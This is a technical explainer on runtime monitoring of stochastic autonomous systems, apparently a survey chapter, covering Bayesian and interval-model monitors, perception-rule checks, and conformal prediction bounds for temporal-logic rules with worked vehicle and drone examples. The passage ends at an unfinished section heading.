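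In his MIT master's thesis, *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems*, Wilcox (2010) applied this idea to a system that steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. One rule is that once an actuator fails, the system must never again receive control of the car. No sensor directly measures whether the steering actuator has failed, so if the system commands a turn and the steering sensor shows no movement, either the actuator or the sensor could be broken.

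The monitor therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. At every step it predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction using the new reading. Suppose the actuator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken, the sensor has a 3 in 10,000 chance, and the two are never broken at once. A reading of "no movement" rules out the possibility that both work, so the probability of a broken actuator rises to 25% and that of a broken sensor to 75%.

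Then a camera shows the car turning. If the camera shows this 5% of the time when the actuator is broken and 95% of the time when it works, the broken and working cases have weights of 0.25 × 0.05 and 0.75 × 0.95. Dividing the first weight by their sum gives a 1.7% probability that the actuator is broken. If the system received control now, the probability that it had broken the rule would also be 1.7%.

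For this rule, the monitor has to track whether there has been a failure so far and whether the rule has already been broken, as well as the car's present state, because an actuator that works now may have failed earlier and recovered. Wilcox shows that estimating the car's state and the rule's state separately gives wrong probabilities, because the two depend on each other. Storing every possible history would be correct, but that version ran out of memory after nine readings. Wilcox instead keeps a single probability distribution over the combinations of car state and rule state. With four actuator modes and three rule states, there are at most 12 combinations.

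This monitor processed 200,000 readings in 7.2 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. It gave normal runs a probability above 99.99% of satisfying the rule and faulty runs a probability of zero. The result for faulty runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wilcox chose runs in which every explanation of the readings included a failure. The computation per reading grows with the square of the number of combinations, so with a million combinations, one update could take roughly a trillion operations.

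### When the probabilities are uncertain too

Someone has to supply the failure probabilities in Wilcox's model, such as 0.0001. If engineers instead estimate them from data, the estimates for rare situations can be far off because there are few examples. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) therefore learn an interval hidden Markov model, in which the next hidden state depends only on the present one and every transition has a lowest and a highest probability.

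Suppose the learning method is used to estimate how likely a vehicle waiting beside a runway is to drive onto it in the next step. The method starts with a range of almost 0 to almost 1, here 0.01 to 0.99, and gives it the weight of, for example, 10 observations. If the vehicle moves onto the runway in 2 of 10 cases, the range becomes 0.11 to 0.60. If it does so in 18 of 90 cases instead, the range becomes 0.18 to 0.28. Situations that rarely occur in the data therefore keep wide ranges.

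During operation, the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges gives. If the alarm threshold is 0.25, it would raise an alarm in both cases, while a monitor using the plain estimate of 0.2 would not.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulations that included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. They compared it with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities, and with two monitors that learn risk directly from the observations without a model of the system. One of these used regression. The other used a neural network with conformal prediction, which puts an error bound on new predictions based on past errors. Averaged over all alarm thresholds, the results for the aircraft were:

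| Monitor | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Interval model | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The rates of missed hazards are high because the average includes thresholds near 1, at which almost nothing triggers an alarm. The interval model stays close to the ideal monitor and is slightly more cautious. The neural network misses far fewer hazards but raises false alarms half the time. Skurka and colleagues explain that the network's method was designed for systems without random behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about conformal prediction in general.

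In a simulation of two robots, a model that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the runs, usually by a little, while a model that used probability intervals almost always overestimated it. The difference mattered more in an artificial test with very rare situations, where the single-probability model rated some high-risk runs as low-risk.

This caution makes the monitor slower. One estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval model, 1.8 with the ordinary model and 0.003 with regression, although the team had not optimised its code. For the finer of two aircraft models, with about 10,800 states, every method gave risk estimates far from the ideal, and learning a model twice that size didn't finish within 12 hours. When the researchers withheld some variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, even the interval model underestimated some risks. The proof that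 the monitor never underestimates risk applies only if the true probabilities lie inside the learned ranges, and a finite amount of data can't ensure that.

### When a neural network supplies the predicates

The errors discussed so far have known limits or probabilities. Camera errors are harder to handle because the predicate "a pedestrian is ahead" comes from a neural network, which can fail to detect a person completely. One response is to write rules about the network's detections. For example, a pedestrian detected in frames 1, 2 and 4 of a video was almost certainly there in frame 3 too.

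STL is awkward for such rules because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (2021) describes an online monitor for a logic that can refer to individual objects, frames and the boxes a network draws around objects. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of a rule that an object that disappears from the right of the image can reappear only from the right during the next second. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) searches recordings for patterns, such as a traffic sign that is visible for up to 200 frames before a vehicle or pedestrian covers it. This helps to distinguish a network's mistakes from cases where an object was really hidden.

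These rules rely on the tracking software to recognise that two boxes show the same object. If the software gives the pedestrian a new number in frame 4, the monitor registers one person vanishing and another appearing. The rules also check only consistency, so they can't reveal a person whom the network misses in every frame. Detecting that person requires an independent sensor such as lidar.

#### Rules written as distances between images

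A predicate such as "the robot gripper is holding the object" has no obvious formula in terms of pixels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines such predicates with reference images instead. A pretrained network converts the reference images and the current camera image into embeddings. The predicate is true if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold.

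In one example, the references show an object that the gripper is not holding, the threshold is 0.409, and the rule is that this must always remain the case:

| Frame | Distance to nearest reference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The monitor reports a violation at frame 15, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

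Engineers set the threshold using recordings with known answers. They can choose the value that best balances missed events against false detections, or use conformal prediction to limit the share of missed events. In a simulated navigation task, conformal prediction raised the share of goal events detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor scored 0.81 on the F1 scale, which combines these two shares and has a maximum of 1. A vision-language model that answered questions about the same images scored 0.39. But the test covered only five recordings, and the comparison model was a small one from 2024, so current models might do much better. The monitor identified the correct order of steps in four of the five recordings and failed on the one in which different steps had similar embeddings. It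 scored only 0.59 on a simulated task of sorting coloured blocks.

#### One camera monitor for many rules

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* trains a network to estimate from images the margins of ordinary predicates, such as clearance to the front. Engineers can then change the rule without retraining the network, as long as the new rule uses the same predicates. The rules concern the recent past, such as "the clearance has been sufficient for the last four steps".

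The monitor subtracts an error bound from the estimated margin and certifies the rule as satisfied only if the result is positive. With a bound of 0.8, an estimated margin of 1.5 passes, while one of 0.5 leaves the verdict uncertain. Conformal prediction sets the bound so that it holds at least 90% of the time.

The researchers compared two designs. The "rolling" monitor estimates 7 current margins at each step, stores them and computes the temporal part of the rule from the stored values. The "semantic-basis" monitor directly estimates 70 quantities, such as "the lowest clearance over the last four steps". The rolling monitor's task is easier at each step, but for a rule that spans a long period, its error bound has to cover the worst of many estimates. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, the rolling monitor had the tighter bound for the shortest rule, 0.21 against 0.33. For a rule that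 looked back 16 steps, its bound was 2.25, against 0.56 for the semantic-basis monitor.

On Waymo's driving data, the semantic-basis monitor certified sufficient front clearance over the last four steps in 97% of cases, and the rolling monitor did so in 91%. For a harder rule, which the cars satisfied 62% of the time, the semantic-basis monitor issued certificates in 33% of cases and the rolling monitor in 16%. About 9% of the semantic-basis monitor's certificates for that rule were wrong, compared with 3% of the rolling monitor's, so a monitor that certifies more often isn't necessarily safer.

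These figures come from a guarantee for one randomly chosen moment. When the bound had to hold throughout a driving scene, the monitors could certify the harder rule only 4% and 3% of the time. The images were also small overhead views that the researchers drew from recorded positions. Real camera images, with glare, rain and hidden objects, would probably require wider bounds and leave more cases uncertain.

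### If the noise model is wrong

Each approach moves the uncertainty into an assumption that someone has to justify:

| Approach | Assumption | Cost in the experiments | Effect of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of possible states | No error exceeds its stated limit | Under 100 microseconds per reading | A definite verdict may be wrong |
| Belief over hidden states | The probabilities are correct | 36 microseconds per reading with up to 12 combinations | The reported risk is too high or too low |
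| Interval Markov model | The true probabilities lie in the learned ranges, and no relevant variable is missing | 20 milliseconds per estimate with about 2,000 states | The monitor may underestimate the risk |
| Distances between embeddings | The network separates the situations that the rule distinguishes | Reference images and labelled recordings for each predicate | The monitor confuses one situation with another |
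| Reusable camera monitor | Conditions in use match those in the calibration data | About 1,000 calibration scenes with known answers | The error bound fails more often than promised |

Sets of possible values suit sensors with reliable error limits, such as an encoder on a robot's joint. For a camera, any reliable limit may be too wide to be useful, so a statistical bound is often the only practical choice. The interval model is most useful where engineers can simulate many runs and describe the system with a few thousand states.

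A set-based monitor can sometimes detect when a reading contradicts its assumptions. Suppose the front car's speed must be between 21 and 28.5 m/s, but the next reading puts it between 30 and 34. No speed fits both ranges, so either the reading or the assumption is wrong. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a separate verdict for such contradictions. This verdict can replace even an earlier "satisfied" or "violated", which would otherwise be permanent.

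Many errors cause no contradiction within a single sensor's readings. If the front car is doing 22 m/s and a faulty sensor steadily reports 25 to 27, the monitor will classify a 50-metre gap as safe, although the rear car needs 56 metres. Gap measurements can reveal the fault. If the rear car holds 30 m/s and the gap shrinks by 8 metres in one second, the front car can't have been doing 25.

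## Can a monitor warn before a rule is broken?

A correct verdict can still come too late. The drone in the geofence example needs 45 metres to stop, so if its monitor reports a violation only at the fence, the drone ends up 45 metres outside. An insulin pump's dose can cause harm hours later. To warn in time, a monitor has to forecast future readings.

The simplest forecast assumes that everything keeps its current velocity. Driverless cars routinely use a measure based on this assumption, time to collision, according to *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024). The paper notes that ignoring changes in velocity can make the forecast too cautious or wrong.

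Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Both are travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres apart, when the front vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s². Their speeds are still equal at that instant, so a forecast that assumes constant velocity gives an infinite time to collision and predicts no violation. If the rear car doesn't react, the gap will fall below 10 metres in 2.6 seconds. The same forecast can also predict a violation that won't happen. Suppose the car is instead closing in at 10 m/s from 30 metres away but is already braking at 4 m/s². The forecast predicts a violation in 2 seconds, but the gap will never shrink below 17.5 metres if the vehicle ahead holds its speed.

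Engineers have two main ways to make a monitor warn before a rule is broken. They can use a motion model to compute every state the machine could reach, or they can train a predictor on recorded runs and measure how far off its forecasts tend to be.

### Computing where a drone could go

Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2020), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, built a collision monitor for a drone whose position and velocity it can measure but whose turning rate it can't. The monitor keeps a list of possible turning rates, each with a probability. Every 0.4 seconds it does the following:

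1. It compares each turning rate with the latest measurements and updates the probabilities.
2. For each turning rate, it finds the region the drone could reach in the next 2, 4 or 6 seconds, allowing for measurement errors, changes in speed and further turning.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all turning rates whose region touches the obstacle.
4. It predicts a collision if the total exceeds 95%.

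If the monitor gives "straight on" a probability of 60%, "gentle left" 30% and "sharp left" 10%, and only the first two regions touch the obstacle, the total is 90% and the monitor raises no alarm. The total is an upper bound on the collision probability, because a drone can fly through a region without hitting the obstacle in it. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the reachable regions gave a bound of 8.6%, while simulated flights gave a collision probability of 4.7%.

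Computing such regions during a flight is usually too slow. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) estimates that a car looking 3 to 5 seconds ahead needs the result within 10 to 100 milliseconds, whereas offline methods took minutes for models with 6 to 12 variables. Computing time typically grows exponentially with the number of variables, as *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) notes, and a realistic car model can have ten.

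Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by doing the computation before take-off. A drone's motion follows the same equations at any position and heading, so they computed regions for 5,600 cases with the drone at the origin, flying along one axis. This took less than four hours on 25 processor cores. In flight, the monitor looks up the right region, then shifts and rotates it to match the drone's actual position and heading. One prediction took about 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

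A test of the monitor used 200 segments of a recorded drone flight, half straight and half turning, with imaginary obstacles 5 metres wide. When the obstacle lay on the drone's path, the monitor predicted the collision every time, even 6 seconds ahead. A comparison method that simulated 100 flights for each turning rate missed 31% of the collisions on straight segments 2 seconds ahead and 97% 6 seconds ahead.

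The monitor's caution led to many false alarms. On turning segments, it wrongly predicted a collision in the following shares of cases:

| Distance of obstacle from the path | 2 s ahead | 4 s ahead | 6 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 20 m | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| 50 m | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 70 m | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 m | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 200 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The regions grow with time because the drone could turn either way at every step. A 6-second warning would be almost useless in a city, where there is nearly always a building within 50 metres. In open country, the monitor could use it as an early notice and wait for the 2-second forecast to confirm it.

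*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) notes that when a monitor combines precomputed regions with Bayesian estimation, the mathematical guarantee covers only the bounds on the regions, not the estimates. If the probabilities for the turning rates are wrong, the total calculated from them will be wrong too.

#### Asking whether any manoeuvre would still work

Predicting what a drone will do requires some knowledge of its autopilot, which may be proprietary or a neural network. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement* (Yoon, Chou and colleagues, 2019) presents a monitor that instead checks whether any sequence of commands could still keep the drone inside its geofence with a chosen probability.

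Suppose a drone is 60 metres from the fence, flying towards it at 15 m/s, and can slow down by at most 2 m/s². If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 7.5 seconds and 56 metres, about 4 metres short of the fence. If wind and errors in the model could carry it 5 metres further at the chosen probability, the monitor raises the alarm. For a straight fence, the check takes only a few multiplications because the best command is always full acceleration away from the fence.

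Yoon and colleagues fitted their model to 800 seconds of flight data and tested it on later parts of the same flight, using 250 randomly placed fences and horizons of 0.4 to 12 seconds. They report that the monitors missed fewer than 1% of violations and had a false-alarm rate below 0.3%. But the data came from one flight in light wind, and the shortest horizons leave almost no time to act.

This kind of monitor can miss a violation if a safe manoeuvre exists but the autopilot doesn't choose it. When it does raise an alarm, even the best manoeuvre may no longer prevent the violation. Such an alarm suits an air traffic manager who needs to know that a drone is about to enter an airport, but a pilot would want an earlier warning.

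A monitor can also forecast further ahead by inferring the machine's goal. If a drone is flying towards a mountain, extrapolating its motion predicts a crash, but a monitor that infers the goal "reach A and avoid the mountain" predicts that it will turn. Sankaranarayanan reports in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems* that inferring goals makes forecasts more accurate over longer horizons. However, the method uses a simplified model of motion, and the monitor can recognise only a few goals.

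### Conformal prediction, step by step

Neural networks can forecast motion without a model of the machine, but a forecast alone doesn't show how reliable it is. For this reason, the predictive shield for diabetes patients used a fixed safety margin of 10 mg/dL. Conformal prediction instead calculates the margin from past errors. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) showed how to apply it to rules in STL.

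Take the rule *always[0,3] (gap > 10)*, whose robustness is the smallest margin above 10 metres during the next 3 seconds. Engineers record a set of runs and use some of them to train a forecasting network. They set the others aside as calibration runs. For each calibration run, they give the network only the first part, let it forecast the rest, and compare the predicted robustness with the actual one:

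| Calibration run | Predicted margin (m) | Actual margin (m) | Error score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The error score is the predicted value minus the actual one, so a positive score means the forecast was too optimistic. A forecast that was too pessimistic gets a negative score and can't create false confidence.

With k calibration runs and an allowed failure rate δ, the engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick number p, where

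*p = (k + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.*

For 99 runs and 95% coverage, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 2.1 metres. During operation, the monitor subtracts 2.1 metres from every predicted margin:

| Predicted margin (m) | Lower bound (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.9 | assurance that the car will obey the rule, at 95% coverage |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | no assurance |

The car is still forecast to obey the rule with a margin of 1.5 metres. The monitor returns "no assurance" because forecast errors larger than that were too common in the calibration runs.

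The proof relies on ranking the new run's error score with those of the 99 calibration runs. If all 100 runs come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the first 95. The guarantee holds for any forecasting method and any pattern of errors, but a poor network produces large errors and therefore a large deduction.

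If p is larger than k, there is no score to pick and the bound is infinite. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method that bounds the error of the predicted state at every future moment and computes the lowest robustness within those bounds. It can show which part of a rule is at risk and when. But all the bounds must hold at once, so the method divides the allowed failure rate among them. With 200 future moments and 95% coverage, each bound may fail only 0.025% of the time, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs.

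In both methods, the network forecasts motion without using the rule, so if the rule changes, engineers recalculate the error scores but don't have to retrain the network.

### Tests on a fighter jet and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. In one, an F-16 manoeuvred to avoid hitting the ground, and the rule was to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing.

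In the other, a car had to follow a long left turn. One rule limited its distance from the lane's centre to 2.25 metres. The other required it, whenever it was 1.25 metres or more off centre, to return within 5 seconds and stay closer than that for another 5. Two neural networks took turns as the driver. One had learned by imitating expert driving, and the other used a learned safety function, called a control barrier function. For each driver there were 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. All the tests aimed for 95% coverage:

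| Test | Runs in which the error stayed within the bound | Runs that broke the rule despite an assurance |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation driver, lane centre | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier-function driver, lane centre | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation driver, recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier-function driver, recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The result of 92 is within the range expected by chance in 100 runs. The last column looks better than 95% because the car often obeys the rule even when the bound fails. For example, if the monitor's lower bound on the margin is 0.9 metres and the actual margin is 0.5 metres, the bound has failed but the car has obeyed the rule. The column doesn't show how often the monitor withheld an assurance, so a monitor that never gave one would score 0, the best possible result.

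The indirect method also gave no false assurances for the F-16, but its estimates were more cautious. With 5,680 calibration runs and 200 future moments, the formula uses the largest error at each moment. Lindemann and colleagues didn't try this method on the car because 200 calibration runs were too few.

### What 95% coverage does and doesn't promise

The 95% is an average over all runs like the calibration runs. Suppose 90% of a car's trips are in dry weather, where the bound holds 99% of the time, and 10% are in rain, where it holds only 59% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, so the guarantee is correct even though the bound fails on about two in five rainy trips.

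The guarantee allows the bound to fail in 5% of all runs, but the error rate among the monitor's assurances can be higher. If the monitor gives an assurance in only half of the runs, all the failures could be in that half, and 10% of the assurances could be wrong.

The calibration runs are a random sample, and the 95% is also an average over the samples the engineers might have drawn. With 99 calibration runs, a particular monitor's actual coverage usually lies between about 91% and 98%. More runs narrow this range.

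The guarantee covers a single forecast, at a time fixed in advance, but an online monitor makes a new forecast whenever a reading arrives. If each forecast has a 5% chance of failure, every run of 20 forecasts could contain at least one failed bound without violating the guarantee. To get a bound that holds for the whole trip, a designer has to calibrate it on the largest error from each trip, which makes the bound wider.

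One partial remedy for the rainy-day problem is to let the bound vary with the situation. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a second model estimates how difficult each forecast is, and the method divides every error score by that estimate. If the calibrated factor is 1.5 and the second model predicts an error of 1 metre in dry weather and 3 metres in rain, the monitor subtracts 1.5 metres in dry weather and 4.5 metres in rain. The guarantee is still an average, but the failures should be spread more evenly.

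### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

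Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. Catching every dangerous run would barely change this percentage, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to almost 50%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how disruptive the response is, so it may be enough to justify easing off the accelerator but not opening a parachute.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem. A 95% guarantee means that the bound holds in 95% of all runs, not that the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If only 0.1% of runs are dangerous, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold in more than 95% of runs. Guaranteeing that at most a tenth of the dangerous runs receive a false assurance would require an allowed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That requires at least 9,999 calibration runs and usually a much larger deduction, which leaves more safe runs without an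 assurance.

### When conditions change

The ranking argument works only if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. Engineers often calibrate in a simulator and operate in the real world, or calibrate in summer and drive in winter. After such a distribution shift, errors may be larger than any in the calibration data, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. There are several ways to correct for this, each with drawbacks.

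#### Bounds that allow for a shift

Zhao and colleagues make the bound larger to cover every shift up to a chosen size ε. One measure they use for the size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If ε is 0.03, an error that stays below some value 98% of the time in calibration does so at least 95% of the time in operation. Engineers who want 95% coverage therefore calibrate for 98%:

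*p = (k + 1) × (1 − δ + ε), rounded up.*

With 99 calibration runs, the monitor now uses the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If that error is 2.8 metres, a predicted margin of 3.0 metres leaves a bound of only 0.2 metres.

This method gives no finite bound when the shift ε is at least as large as the allowed failure rate δ, however many calibration runs there are. A 95% guarantee therefore can't cover a shift of 0.05 or more.

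In their F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random noise in altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet and estimated the resulting shift at 0.142. With a target of 80% coverage, this modest change required a much more cautious bound, set at roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 80th. Over 50 repetitions, the robust method reached 80% coverage, while the ordinary method fell short. At a target of 95%, the robust method would have given no bound.

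Zhao and colleagues' second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down. The box's starting area moved by one centimetre in each direction between calibration and testing, a shift they estimated at 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the set-up. They again aimed for 80%, and their versions of the indirect method reached it. These versions scale the errors at different moments to a common size and use only the largest error from each run. They don't have to divide the failure rate among hundreds of moments, so their bounds were less cautious than those of the earlier indirect method.

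Someone still has to choose ε. For these tests, Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing hundreds of runs from the old and new conditions. A team that already had hundreds of runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. Without such runs, the team has to judge how different the real world might be, and the guarantee depends on that judgement.

#### Reweighting the calibration runs

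If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues introduced this form of conformal prediction in 2019.

Suppose 89 of the 99 calibration runs took place on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, but the car now drives on wet roads half the time. Each wet run then counts about nine times as much as a dry one. The new run also gets a weight, because its error is still unknown. For 95% coverage on a new wet-road run, the bound is the largest of the 99 calibration errors. The bound is this conservative because only ten of the calibration runs were on wet roads.

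Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of conditions has changed, and that forecasts on wet roads are as accurate as before. It can't help with snow if no calibration runs took place in snow.

#### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive methods, which Emmanuel Candès and Isaac Gibbs introduced in 2021, don't require an estimate of the shift. The monitor checks each forecast once the outcome is known and makes later forecasts more or less cautious. In a simple version for 95% coverage, it adds 0.19 metres to the deduction after every bound that fails and subtracts 0.01 metres after every bound that holds. The increases and decreases balance when 1 bound in 20 fails, so the long-run failure rate settles near 5% even if conditions keep changing.

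The bound lags after a sudden change. If the necessary deduction jumps from 2.1 to 4.0 metres when it starts to snow, the bound has to fail ten times before it catches up. A larger step would shorten the delay but make the bound swing more in normal conditions. The method also needs to observe outcomes soon after each forecast. That works for forecasting a gap 3 seconds ahead, but less well for an insulin dose that takes hours to act. A correct long-run average also gives little assurance for a machine whose first serious failure could kill someone.

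### Futures that split into distinct possibilities

A car approaching a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If the road to the right is one-way in the wrong direction, only turning right breaks the law. A forecast that averages the three choices may describe a path that matches none of them. A single robustness interval covering all three has to stretch from clearly negative to clearly positive, so the planner can't use it to identify which choice is safe.

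Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, calculate a separate interval for each choice. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, produces a large number of possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts them into left, right and straight. For each group, the monitor computes the robustness of every future and takes the range of the middle 90%. It then widens or narrows this range using the errors of calibration runs from the same group, so each interval has its own 90% guarantee.

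They compared the total width of these intervals with that of a single interval in simulated tasks:

| Task | Width of single interval | Total width of separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.2 | 10.8 |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Crossroads with both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 |
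| Room with obstacles | 1.1 | infinite |

Splitting halves the interval's width when the choices have very different consequences. It doesn't help with the distance rule, because the car obeyed that rule whichever way it went. In the room with obstacles, the moving agent rarely took two of the four routes, so some situations had too few calibration runs for a finite bound. An infinite interval at least shows that the monitor has too little data about that route.

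Cairoli and colleagues write that every group reached the desired coverage, but they report 86.6% for one of the choices at the crossroads and 86.2% for one route through the room, both slightly below the target. A designer who relies on a guarantee for each choice should check the groups individually.

The separate intervals are most useful when the monitored car makes the choice, because its planner can reject the right turn but can't decide what a pedestrian does. In the task with a pedestrian who might cross and is sometimes hidden by a tree, the interval for going straight moved towards a violation. When someone new enters the scene, the monitor also updates its calibration data with simulated behaviour, which corrects the distribution shift only if that behaviour matches the real person's.

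### Keeping the observed past apart from the predicted future

Many rules combine something that has happened with something that must happen next, such as "if a pedestrian has been visible in the last 3 seconds, stay below 20 km/h for the next 5". The monitor can check the first part against its readings but can only forecast the second. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes a logic, SplitLTL, in which engineers must write the two parts separately.

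The monitor checks the past part once, on the recorded trace. If the past part is true, the monitor checks the future part on every trajectory the car's planner proposes. Suppose the options are to continue at 30 km/h, slow to 15 km/h, or stop. If a pedestrian was visible 2 seconds ago, the monitor rejects the first option and the planner chooses between the other two. If nobody has been visible, all three remain available. The monitor filters actions before the car takes them, instead of giving a verdict on the whole run.

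Ulus handles both parts with the same software, which was built for rules about the past. A predicted trajectory is already complete, so the software can read it backwards, which turns a rule about the future into one about the past.

Speed still matters, because a modern planner may generate thousands of trajectories with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, which is within the range Ulus reports for the software, checking 2,000 trajectories of 300 states against one rule would take 60 milliseconds. Ulus suggests sharing calculations between rules and trajectories to reduce this time.

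The proposal includes no experiments on a vehicle, and it assigns no probability to the trajectories. A conformal bound could provide one by requiring each trajectory to satisfy the future part with enough margin to cover forecast errors. Without that margin, the monitor will accept a trajectory forecast to stay just below 20 km/h, even if the car usually ends up 2 km/h faster than its planner predicts.

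## Why are specifications hard to write for random environments?

A rule that something must never happen is usually too strict to guarantee in a stochastic environment. Suppose the rule is that a car must never pass within a metre of a pedestrian, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it in each hour of driving. The chance of at least one violation in 10,000 hours is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers those hours in a single day, so it will probably break the rule within a day or two. That one violation won't show whether the cars drive worse than their designers intended.

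A worst-case rule avoids this problem by requiring the car to stay safe whatever other people do. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb could step out 5 metres ahead at any moment. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) or less, so it would have to pass every bus stop at that speed or slower. For a drone in wind, there may be no worst case. If engineers model gusts with a normal distribution, a gust can exceed any limit with some small probability, so no distance from the fence guarantees that the drone will stay inside.

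### Putting a probability into the rule

A chance constraint replaces "never" with a limit on probability, such as "the probability that the drone crosses the fence during a flight is at most 1%". Suppose that at the drone's closest approach, the wind shifts it towards or away from the fence by a normally distributed distance with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres. The drone then has to plan for the following distances:

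| Allowed probability of crossing | Planned distance from the fence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.7 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.4 m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 m |

Under a normal distribution, each hundredfold reduction in risk requires less than 3 extra metres. But the last row depends on how often extreme gusts occur, and they are the gusts with the least data. If they are more common than the normal distribution predicts, 9.5 metres is too little.

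Probabilistic versions of STL put such limits inside rules about time. In PrSTL, which Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor introduced in 2016, a predicate can have its own limit, such as "the gap exceeds 10 metres with probability at least 99%". An engineer then has to decide whether the 99% applies to each reading or to the whole run. If a car takes 60 independent readings in a minute, each with a 99% chance of exceeding 10 metres, the chance that all 60 do is about 55%. The car would satisfy a rule requiring 99% for each reading but violate one requiring 99% for the whole minute.

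The position of the probability matters even more in "if ..., then ..." rules. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, faced this choice when they added probabilities to FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. Several of their examples concern an aircraft that must detect runway incursions, such as a vehicle on the runway during take-off. Suppose incursions happen in 1% of take-offs and the detector never works. The following two rules then give opposite results:

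| Rule | Result for the useless detector |
|---|---|
| With probability at least 99%: if there is an incursion, the system detects it | satisfied, because 99% of take-offs have no incursion |
| If there is an incursion: with probability at least 99%, the system detects it | violated, because it detects none |

Mavridou and colleagues therefore place the probability after the condition. Their tool could express 334 of the 391 requirements they collected, including all 21 from an aerospace company. Many of the remaining 57 involved time windows that don't start immediately, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units from now".

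A simple numerical mistake can completely change a probabilistic rule. The English version of one of the company's requirements specifies detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formal version has a threshold of 0.9999. A detector that missed 99 out of 100 incursions would satisfy the English version as written.

### Which probability, and who sets the limit?

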